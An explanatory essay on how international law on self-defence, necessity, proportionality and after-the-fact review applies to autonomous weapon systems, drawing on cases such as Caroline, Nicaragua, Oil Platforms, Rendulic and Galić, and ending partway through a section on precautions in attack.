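# Human judgement and after-the-fact review in the law on autonomous military force

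## Autonomous weapons and the legal tests they must meet

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on such weapons against incoming missiles since about 1980, and armed forces now use them against radars, vehicles and, by some accounts, people. International law allows force only under conditions such as necessity and proportionality. Nobody can list beforehand all the facts that would meet those conditions, so the person who uses force must judge whether the situation meets them. Investigators or judges usually decide afterwards whether that person judged properly. The user of an autonomous weapon stops making choices some time before it strikes, and lawyers disagree about whether the law can accommodate that gap.

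### From activation to engagement

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after activation. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find that the 2026 UN definition largely matches the American one. The selection is mechanical. The user sets a target profile, which describes a kind of target by features that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature. After activation, the weapon scans its surroundings and applies force when its sensor readings match the profile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes this process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and adds that it need not involve artificial intelligence.

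So people choose a category of target, and the machine finds a specific target within it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in an earlier study also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that whoever sends the weapon out will therefore not necessarily know what it will hit, or where, when and in what circumstances.

The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. It protects ships against missiles, which can leave a crew only seconds to respond. During an engagement, the gun searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without input from the crew (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Aegis system on American warships and the US Army's Patriot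 air-defence system also have modes with varying levels of autonomy (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attack are exempt if they target objects rather than people.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies to an area its operators have chosen and searches for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives at the radar if they match, but aborts the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. Its operators need not know where any radar is when they launch it, and it can search for two and a half hours.

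Automated cyber defence software watches a network for traffic that looks like an attack and responds faster than an analyst could. It may block a connection, isolate an infected machine or, in the most aggressive designs, disable the server the attack seems to come from. There is no agreement on whether this software is a weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems excludes cyberspace capabilities, while Lundgren and Wood allow that cyber systems can be autonomous weapons, partly because some cyber-attacks are hard to control once begun. Such software can raise most of the questions about the use of force if it strikes back at machines in another country, but few if it only blocks traffic.

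The classification of some other weapons is also disputed. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari does not, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and never searches or compares. In 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that even the Phalanx detects its targets without selecting them, since people set the parameters.

A decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions a person must approve, is easier to distinguish from an autonomous weapon, at least on paper. Project Maven, an American programme, marks objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks intelligence, such as whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address, and then alerts its operators. Neither system fires weapons. According to Sari, at least one layer of human decision separates the output of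 such software from physical force, though he accepts that some systems reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software proposes.

Three phrases describe the human role. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises or intervenes after activation. The Pentagon calls the first kind of weapon semi-autonomous and the other two autonomous, whether or not a person supervises them. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

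A machine can change roles when its owner changes its settings or orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each strike. By contrast, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, can find and strike targets with no operator involved, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

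### Four settings for necessity and self-defence

Lawyers use the words "necessity" and "self-defence" in four settings. Each has its own test, and different people decide and review.

| Setting | The test | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's resort to force | Necessity in self-defence: the state had no adequate alternative to force in answering an armed attack | The government, or a commander acting on its authority | Other states, the UN Security Council and, where it has jurisdiction, the International Court of Justice |
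| The conduct of hostilities | Military necessity: a legitimate military purpose requires the measure, and the laws of war do not otherwise forbid it | The people who plan, order or carry out the attack | Military investigators, national courts and international criminal courts |
| A state's excuse for breaking an obligation | Plea of necessity: the breach was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | The government | The court or tribunal that hears the dispute |
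| The defence of an individual accused of a crime | Self-defence: the accused responded reasonably and proportionately to an imminent, unlawful attack | The person who used force | The criminal court |

Different reviewers may apply different legal tests to the same use of an autonomous weapon, and one can accept an explanation that another rejects. Suppose a frigate's air-defence gun, in automatic mode, shoots down an aircraft that turns out to be full of passengers. The government may tell the Security Council that it acted in self-defence, and other states may reply that the danger fell short of the nineteenth-century *Caroline* formula, which requires an instant and overwhelming necessity. If there is already a war, investigators will ask separately whether the captain did enough to check that the aircraft was military. If the shot also broke a treaty on civil aviation, the government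 might plead necessity before a tribunal, but would probably fail. If prosecutors charge the captain, the captain may answer that the crew believed they were about to die. Even a state that is entitled to defend itself must obey the laws of war, because they define an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the conduct of hostilities, where military necessity is only one of several tests. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality in attack, they must not attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Reviewers later apply the reasonable commander standard, judging the decision by what a reasonable person would have done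 with the information available at the time.

### Rules, standards and the moment of judgement

No one can decide whether something is "excessive" or "reasonable" without knowing the facts. Lawyers call this kind of test a standard, which leaves the answer to judgement in each case, unlike a rule, which fixes the answer beforehand.

Traffic law contains both rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, so drivers know before they set out what it forbids, and a camera can enforce it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which drivers have to apply on the road. Even 30 kilometres an hour may be too fast in fog outside a school. If there is a crash, a court judges the driver's care months later, and it should consider what the driver could have seen at the time, not what people learned from the crash.

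Discretion is the authority to choose among the actions the rules allow, based on the facts of the case. A police officer who stops a speeding driver has discretion if the law permits either a warning or a fine. The officer's superiors can remove it by ordering a fine for everyone who drives above 60. The officer's discretion is then bound, because the superiors have decided every future case in advance. Under the order, drivers are treated alike and there is less argument at the roadside, but the officer must also fine a man who is rushing his wife to hospital.

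Military law provides checks before and after a state uses a weapon. In a legal review of weapons, a state assesses whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances before it uses that weapon. This review leaves open whether anyone will use the weapon lawfully in a particular case. After-the-fact review, meaning investigation or adjudication once someone has used force, examines that particular use.

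The commander's own judgement comes between the two, and autonomy means that it must be made earlier. The ICRC holds that when commanders activate a weapon, they must assess every strike it could make over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Sari doubts that anyone can complete this assessment at activation, since nobody can weigh the harm around a target before the weapon has selected one.

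### Two kinds of weapon without encoded discretion

An engineer can easily limit a car to 50 kilometres an hour, but instructions for reasonable care are harder to write. The engineer can leave them out, so that the car obeys the limiter but takes no account of fog, or train a model on recordings of careful drivers, in which case the car may well slow down in fog although nobody wrote an instruction about it. Both cars lack encoded discretion, meaning programmer-written instructions for choosing among permitted actions according to the circumstances. A weapon can likewise lack encoded discretion either because its engineers made no provision for discretion or because they trained a model instead of writing instructions.

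The Harpy applies thresholds that people fix before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble the library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the weapon confirms its target by the hostile emission, which is the feature that defines the target category. The weapon's response to a given signal is easy to predict, but its signature library holds no information about what is near the radar, such as an apartment block.

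Requiring a fixed level of certainty is also open to objection. Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that this be more likely than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk posed by misidentification. If he is right, a threshold set before launch will be too lax in some encounters and too strict in others.

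The Israeli SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, Rafael, uses deep learning to learn the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and then recognise the target through its optical sensor. An operator ordinarily assigns a particular target to each bomb, so Sari imagines a wider mission in which such a weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and attacks. It would recognise them by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability would depend on how closely the two correlate. The model may respond to partial cover, an odd angle or a row of parked lorries in ways that nobody specified, some of which might resemble good judgement while others might result from chance patterns in the training data.

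Engineers can freeze a learned model before launch, and testers can then measure how often it errs even if they cannot explain why. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that keeps changing in the field almost certainly could not go through the testing that states require before they field it. The ICRC regards such a weapon as probably indiscriminate by nature, which means that its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law demands. The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a ban that could cover some weapons with frozen models.

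Many designs will mix the two. In Sari's imagined mission, people still set how certain a match must be before the weapon strikes, but they have not specified what counts towards that certainty. The complaint that machines are too rigid to judge necessity therefore applies more to the Harpy than to a learned model, while the complaint that nobody can foresee or explain what the machine will do applies more to the learned model.

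### Three views and three disputed points

Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether the laws of war regulate only the effects of military action or also require human beings to make certain judgements. Some lawyers hold that the law requires a human to decide. Others hold that it regulates conduct regardless of who or what decides, so a machine that complies is as acceptable as a soldier who does. A third group argues that people can decide in advance by setting limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and surroundings. The UN draft texts of 2024 to 2026 allow for this with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning human involvement that varies with the weapon and its setting. The three groups disagree about whether anyone can specify judgements of necessity and proportionality in advance, whether human supervisors really exercise judgement,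 and whether investigators can review a machine's use of force afterwards.

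## Self-defence and necessity as claims made by states

A state under attack may use force without permission. Other states, the UN Security Council and occasionally a court may later reject its reasons. The law relies on the state to judge, before it acts, whether force is necessary. A weapon in automatic mode fires without anyone judging at the time whether force is necessary.

### The *Caroline* and Article 51

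In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, the American steamboat *Caroline* was ferrying men and supplies to rebels on an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed the river at night, drove off the people on board, set the boat alight and sent it towards the falls. One American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. In April 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that Britain would also have to show that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

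Webster's letter also required Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that it could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. "No moment for deliberation" therefore describes a danger that leaves no time to try anything else, not how the British decided, since their commander had ordered the raid some hours earlier. Webster did not think that a formula could settle every dispute. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, quotes his remark that the extent of the right must be "judged of by the circumstances of each particular case". In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's test and argued that the raid had met it, but the two governments never agreed on whether it had.

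When Webster wrote, states could lawfully go to war for many reasons. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits force between states, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must immediately report its actions to the Council. Article 51 mentions neither necessity nor proportionality. Both requirements come from customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

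### What a state has to establish

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applied these requirements in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels against the Nicaraguan government, mined Nicaragua's ports and attacked its oil installations and a naval base. The Court rejected the United States' argument that it was helping to defend El Salvador, where rebels were receiving aid from Nicaragua.

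The Court held that an armed attack is a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. A mere frontier incident does not qualify, and neither does supplying weapons to rebels. The United States still disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Even a state that has suffered an armed attack must show that it needed to respond with force. Roscini explains that it does not have to try negotiation or sanctions first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. While an attack is under way, lawyers presume almost conclusively that peaceful means are inadequate. The presumption weakens once the attack stops, and a late response begins to look like a reprisal, which the law forbids. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found the American measures unnecessary because they began several months after El Salvador's government had repelled the main rebel offensive.

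The older approach to proportionality compares the damage done by each side. Most scholars now compare the response with what the state needs to do to end the attack. On this view, a state may inflict more harm than it has suffered if nothing less would stop the attacker, but it must stop when the attack is over. The American measures also failed this requirement, because mining ports was out of proportion to the aid reaching El Salvador's rebels and because the operations continued long after any attack by Nicaragua could have been expected.

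### Does the doctrine presuppose discretion?

According to Roscini, a state applying these tests may need to estimate whether an attack is imminent, whether one that has stopped will resume, how likely peaceful means are to work, and what response would be enough without being excessive. These are forecasts, and the state may have to make them within hours. It also has a right but no duty to defend itself, so it can leave an attack unanswered, protest, or choose among several lawful responses. This suggests that the doctrine assumes states have discretion.

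*Oil Platforms* (2003) is the main authority against that view. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later, American destroyers attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, which the United States said were used to track convoys by radar and coordinate minelaying. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and four days later the United States destroyed more platforms as part of a larger naval operation. When Iran sued, the United States argued that a state acting in good faith to protect its security should have "a measure of discretion". The Court replied, in paragraph 73 of the judgment, that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion.

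The United States relied on a clause in a 1955 treaty between the two countries that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The International Court of Justice (2003) repeated from *Nicaragua* that necessity under such a clause is not purely a matter for the "subjective judgment" of the state concerned. It did not decide how much latitude the clause gave, because it found that the law of self-defence gave states no latitude in judging necessity.

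A state decides first whether force is necessary, because nobody else could decide in time, but its decision does not bind a later reviewer. Similarly, a taxpayer first calculates what is owed, sometimes using difficult estimates, but the tax office can recalculate the sum, and the taxpayer's sincerity does not reduce it. The state has discretion in the strict sense only when the facts satisfy the legal conditions. It may then hold back or respond, and choose between responses that are both necessary and proportionate.

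It is less clear which facts the reviewer should consider. Roscini holds that a state must assess necessity and proportionality on all the information reasonably available to it at the time. The Court was stricter about the attack itself. It required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile and laid the mine, and held that any failure of proof counted against the United States. The satellite pictures of the supposed launch area were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead gave his statement ten years later. Searchers had found mines with Iranian serial numbers near the damaged warship, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war were laying mines. The Court never explained how much proof would have been enough, and Higgins (2003) criticised this omission in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*.

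### Who reviews the claim

Before 1945, many governments maintained that each state could judge for itself whether it was acting in self-defence. Several said so when they joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, and defence lawyers at Nuremberg relied on their reservations. The lawyers argued that only Germany could decide whether it had to invade Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing, and that its judgement was conclusive. The Tribunal answered, in the text reproduced by the history website PHDN, that such a claim must "ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication", since nobody could otherwise enforce international law.

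The Tribunal then investigated the claim. The German naval staff's diary for 23 March 1940 recorded that no mass British move into Norwegian waters was expected for the time being, and an admiral wrote three days later that a British landing was not a serious prospect. The Allies did have a plan to occupy Norwegian harbours, but Germany had prepared its invasion long before, to gain bases against England and France. Germany's records from before the invasion therefore contradicted the explanation its leaders gave afterwards.

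Reviewers can also consider the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the Charter in the *Nicaragua* case, so it applied customary law, under which a state does not lose the right of self-defence by failing to report. It held, however, that the absence of a report may indicate whether the state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence. The United States had sent no report about its measures against Nicaragua, and the Court counted this against it. Sending a report does little to support a state's claim. In 1987 and 1988 the United States wrote to the Council on the day of each attack on the platforms, but the Court still rejected its claim.

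Courts rarely get the chance to conduct such a review, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), it took jurisdiction in *Oil Platforms* under the 1955 treaty, which protected freedom of commerce. Neither government had mentioned the treaty when the attacks took place. The Court gave its judgment sixteen years after the first attack. It rejected the American claim of self-defence but awarded Iran no reparation, because the attacks had not interrupted any commerce between the two countries that the treaty protected.

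According to *The Oil Platforms Case*, a commentary on the judgment, *Oil Platforms* was the first contested case on the use of force since 1986 to reach a judgment on the merits, although states had brought many others. In 2005 the Court ruled against Uganda, which had seized airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo and called this self-defence against cross-border raids. The Security Council can review any claim, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States vetoed one that called on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment. Most claims of self-defence therefore receive no verdict beyond the reactions of other governments.

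### The plea of necessity

A government that cannot show an armed attack might plead necessity instead. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, allows this plea only if breaking the obligation was the sole way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes that plea or if the state contributed to the situation.

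The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it could reach the coast.

The leading case on necessity, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), concerned dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed in 1977 to build them with Czechoslovakia, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's ecology. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, and that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain, Hungary could have met them by other means, such as treating the water, and Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The Court added that a state pleading necessity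 is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. The state therefore judges first and a reviewer can check that judgement afterwards, much as in self-defence.

The plea of necessity cannot excuse aggression. Article 26 excludes every excuse in the articles for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement, and the Commission counts the prohibition of aggression among these norms. Otherwise a state that had suffered no armed attack could invade its neighbour and claim necessity. In 1980 the Commission's rapporteur, Roberto Ago, left open whether the plea might cover minor incursions short of aggression. The Commission later remarked that the *Caroline* affair had really involved the plea of necessity, at a time when the law on force was quite different.

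### Autonomous weapons and the right of self-defence

None of these rules limits self-defence to particular weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the Charter's provisions on force apply regardless of the weapon used, and it declined to rule out even nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons in advance. In her view, these weapons do not exercise discretion but detect what people have programmed them to detect, so the legality of their fire depends mostly on that programming and on the circumstances in which someone activates them. Supervision after activation can hardly correct a bad decision at either stage.

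She also argues that a state can be confident of meeting the requirements of necessity and proportionality only in the scenarios for which it has programmed the weapon. Both requirements depend on conditions at the time of the attack, and designers cannot foresee all of those conditions.

*Oil Platforms* supports her main conclusion. If necessity is objective, showing that a thoughtful officer made the decision does not help a state's claim, and the claim does not fail merely because a machine fired. For the same reason, careful programming cannot establish self-defence if no armed attack occurred.

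Roscini is more doubtful, arguing that opaque systems are difficult to review and that this seems at odds with a strict and objective test. This objection holds only in some cases. Judges can conclude from wreckage, radar tracks or serial numbers that an attack took place without knowing how a weapon classified its target. Opacity weakens the state's case when the machine's own output is the main evidence of an attack, because the state bears the burden of proof. Roscini is right that a system that reports a 90 per cent likelihood of attack should also indicate its grounds.

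#### Interception and automatic return fire

Shooting down an incoming missile is the easiest case to justify as self-defence. An armed attack has begun once the missile is in the air, even before it lands, and negotiation cannot stop it. Kleczkowska calls the legality of systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and artillery shells, "indisputable", because they only react to attacks already under way. This reasoning holds as long as the object the system intercepts is in fact a rocket or shell.

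Return fire at the launcher is harder to justify, even if it relies on the same radar. Suppose a state sets a battery to fire back automatically at the source of any rocket that crosses its border. The radar can show where the rocket came from, but not who fired it, whether one rocket amounts to an armed attack, or whether more will follow. The United States had years to gather evidence and still could not prove that the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* was Iranian.

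A government could settle some of these matters in advance by activating the battery only after repeated barrages from territory that a known enemy controls. The law permits a single, larger response to a series of attacks, so the government would be judging the whole campaign rather than each rocket. That judgement could soon be out of date if the front moved or the two sides agreed on a ceasefire. Roscini points out that necessity and proportionality apply for as long as the defensive action lasts, so he would require that a person be able to interrupt the machine if peaceful means become feasible or the Security Council takes effective measures.

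#### Anticipatory strikes

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack begins. Those who would allow it usually require the attack to be imminent, which for Roscini means unavoidable and so close that there is no time to do anything else. Some governments have claimed a broader right. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States asserted a right to act against sufficiently serious threats even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

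Kleczkowska advises against using autonomous weapons for any strike in self-defence before an attack has occurred. Their designers would have to specify which data reveal a threat, when the threat calls for force, and how to choose a target and a proportionate response without an attack to measure them against. Governments have not agreed on how to answer these questions when they make such decisions themselves. She thinks governments are much more likely to use machines to assess threats and leave a person to authorise the strike.

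Roscini discusses a proposal by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that the law should expand anticipatory self-defence if AI can foresee attacks better than people can. He objects that a forecast is only a probability. There is also little data to forecast from, because states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances varied so much that one attack may be of little help in predicting another.

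Early warning also gives a state more time to negotiate, appeal to the Security Council or strengthen its defences, so the further ahead a machine can predict a threat, the harder it becomes to show that force was the only option. More data would not remove this difficulty. A government might cite *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* for the idea that a certain but distant peril can be imminent, but that case concerned a treaty on dams, and Hungary lost partly because it had alternatives.

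#### Mistaken detection

An air-defence system may fire at an attacker that does not exist. The government might then report to the Security Council that it acted in self-defence, as the United States did after one of its cruisers shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. If a court followed *Oil Platforms*, the government would have to prove that an armed attack had occurred, and it could not. It might reply that the Court in that case did not consider an honest mistake about whether there had been an attack, because a missile had certainly struck the *Sea Isle City* and the Court had to decide only who was responsible. That question remains open. Kleczkowska suggests that a "fatal mistake" or an unforeseen failure of the system supplying the data might excuse the state, but she cites no authority for this. The plea of necessity would not help, since it requires a peril that actually exists.

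If the law does excuse reasonable mistakes, a reviewer would have to decide whose belief must be reasonable. A gun with a fixed threshold has no beliefs, so the reviewer would look instead at the people who set the threshold and switched the gun on, and at what they knew about its false alarms.

Roscini fears that machines will use force where a person would have held back. He cites a Soviet submarine near Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. American depth charges were exploding around it, and its commander decided to launch a nuclear torpedo. Another officer refused to authorise the launch because the explosions did not prove that war had begun. A device programmed to fire on detecting nearby explosions would have fired. The episode is weaker evidence that people are generally more cautious than machines, since the commander heard the same explosions and decided to launch.

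#### Automated cyber responses

A fast automated response is most attractive in cyber defence, where an attack may do its damage before an analyst reads the first alert. But cyber defence is also where a machine can most easily misidentify the attacker. Roscini warns that an early-warning system might mistake unusual activity in an unfriendly country's networks for an impending attack. An adversary could also deceive the system with forged addresses or a network of hijacked computers. Software that struck back at the apparent source might disable a hospital's server in a neutral country.

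Many intrusions fall short of an armed attack, and a state may not respond to these with force. Even when an intrusion is grave enough to count as an armed attack, the state must rely on defences short of force if they would suffice. Software that can stop an attack by blocking traffic or isolating infected machines therefore removes the justification for a destructive response. It also gives people time to find out who was responsible.

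A milder reply, such as disabling a foreign server for an hour, might violate another state's rights without amounting to force. The responding state could then try to plead necessity, particularly if the server's owner was also a victim. It would have to show that nothing else could have averted a grave peril. The plea would also be harder to sustain if the state had left its own network badly protected, because it would then have contributed to the situation.

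### Machine speed and the *Caroline* formula

Webster's formula suits a machine well when an attack allows only seconds to respond. A ship's crew facing a missile have no choice of means and no moment for deliberation, but an automatic gun can act in time. The formula does not prevent a government from deliberating beforehand about which signals should make the gun fire.

The need for a fast response depends on how long the attack leaves the defender to act, so responding fast does not prove that speed was necessary. A machine may reply in a millisecond to a threat that would have taken a day to do any harm. The law does not generally require haste. A state may take time to identify its attacker or try peaceful means without losing the right of self-defence, provided that its eventual response still serves to stop an attack or prevent its repetition.

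A state can also create its own emergency by installing a system that fires before anyone can deliberate or telephone the other government. Article 25 expressly denies the plea of necessity to a state that contributed to its predicament. The law of self-defence has no such rule, but a reviewer could reach a similar result by asking whether a reasonably available alternative, such as a slower setting or a system that only intercepts, might have been enough.

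Roscini would require a system that decides on force to first demand that the attacker stop, or to leave an operator time to do so, unless the demand would clearly be futile. The exception plainly covers a gun defending a ship against a missile. It would seldom cover a system that responds to troops gathering at a border, since the other government could still order them back. If that government had also automated its defences, a strike prompted by a false alarm would be a real attack on it, and it could then be lawful for its machines to fire back.

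## How the law judges people who use force

The International Court of Justice tests a state's claim of self-defence against the facts, so a sincere mistake by the state's officers may not save the claim. Courts usually make more allowance for mistakes when they judge individuals. They ask what a commander or soldier knew and believed at the time, and often whether a reasonable person could have believed the same. How much allowance they make and whose decisions they examine depend on whether they are applying the laws of war, human rights law or criminal law.

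### Military necessity and the Hostages case

Military necessity developed as a limit on violence. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces it to writers such as Emer de Vattel, who argued in the eighteenth century that the right to use force in war extends only as far as the need for it. The Lieber Code, which the Union issued to its soldiers in 1863 during the American Civil War, let them kill armed enemies but banned cruelty for its own sake.

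Lawyers still use the definition of military necessity that an American military tribunal gave at Nuremberg in 1948, when it judged German generals for killing hostages and destroying property in occupied countries. The judges held that necessity permits any amount and kind of force that will make the enemy submit with the least expenditure of time, life and money, but only "subject to the laws of war". The generals had treated necessity as a complete justification and as something they could determine themselves. The tribunal replied that commanders must obey the rules even if they lose a battle or a war as a result. *The Hostages Trial* (1949), published by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, reproduces much of the judgment.

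Necessity can therefore justify an act only where the rule itself allows for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 permit the destruction of enemy property when the necessities of war urgently require it. The ban on attacking civilians contains no such exception. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) refused to follow two of its earlier judgments, which had described the crime as targeting civilians without military necessity. The judges pointed out that Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states, mentions no exceptions.

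One of the Nuremberg defendants, Lothar Rendulic, relied on the exception for property. He took command of a German army in Lapland in June 1944. In September Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and demanded that the Germans leave within fourteen days. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads, and in October Germany recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him by land and perhaps to come ashore behind him. His army removed most of the population of the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet pursuit was much weaker than he expected.

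The tribunal accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. It acquitted Rendulic on this charge because it had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule and often describe it as subjective, but the judges also found that the conditions he saw were sufficient for an honest commander to reach his conclusion. He knew that the Soviets had ships and usable roads, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. His troops' gun emplacements showed that they really had expected an attack.

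The acquittal is open to criticism over how much Rendulic could have found out. The tribunal sentenced him to twenty years on other counts (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 7*). Another part of the record, also published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, contains the argument against him on Finnmark. He could have learned about Soviet numbers and movements from intercepted radio messages and prisoners, and probably from spies. Ferdinand Jodl, one of his corps commanders, testified that the destruction was plainly unnecessary. Bones and Hatlehol (2024) re-examine the evidence in *The Inclusion of Finnmark’s Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*. They conclude that the American judges did not consider all the available information, and that another Nuremberg tribunal had already convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts.

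The tribunal was less tolerant of ignorance elsewhere in the judgment. It held that a general in charge of occupied territory cannot deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters, and must demand better ones if they are inadequate. He is also responsible for what happens in his absence under a general policy he set, but not ordinarily for how others handle emergencies, unless he later approves their actions.

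The tribunal was discussing occupation, but its reasoning could also apply to autonomous weapons. A commander who approves a target profile and leaves the weapon to run is more like the author of a policy than a general whose subordinates had to improvise. A commander who never read the weapon's test results would find it hard to plead ignorance of its errors.

### Proportionality in attack

The rule of proportionality requires attackers to compare the civilian harm they should expect with the military advantage they anticipate. The advantage has to be substantial and fairly close in time, so a vague hope of shortening the war does not count. It also depends on the state of the battle. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and very little once the column has crossed.

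In *Galić* the ICTY explained how a court should review this comparison. From September 1992 to August 1994, Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, and prosecutors accused him of a campaign of shelling and sniping against the city's inhabitants. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They convicted him and sentenced him to twenty years, which the appeal judges raised to life in 2006.

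Under this test, reviewers compare the attacker with an imaginary person in the same position who has the same information and uses it sensibly. An officer who has a photograph of children playing beside a target therefore cannot avoid responsibility by failing to look at it. ICTY judges read the words "expected" and "anticipated" as referring to what the attacker could foresee, so the number of civilians actually killed, whether none or many, does not decide whether the attack was lawful. The judges cited Germany's declaration, made when it joined the treaty, that reviewers must not rely on hindsight.

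The court examined, among other attacks, the shelling of a crowd at a football match in June 1993. About half the victims were soldiers. The judges still held that anyone planning the attack would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians.

The judges who acquitted Rendulic asked whether he had reached an honest conclusion that the conditions, as they appeared to him, could support. A careless commander might pass that test but fail the one in *Galić* by overlooking what a reasonable person would have noticed. Failing the *Galić* test would not be enough for a criminal conviction, because prosecutors must also prove the mental element of the crime.

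The reasonable commander standard applies this approach to the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, as well as to the facts. In 2000 a committee that advised the ICTY's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia proposed that reviewers weigh the two as a reasonable military commander would. It admitted that commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree in close cases. The standard therefore allows a range of answers, so a reviewer who would have called off an attack may still have to accept the commander's decision to go ahead.

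### Precautions and the duty to stop

Commanders must also take the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published the study by Boulanin and colleagues, lists the main ones. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all operations. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm.

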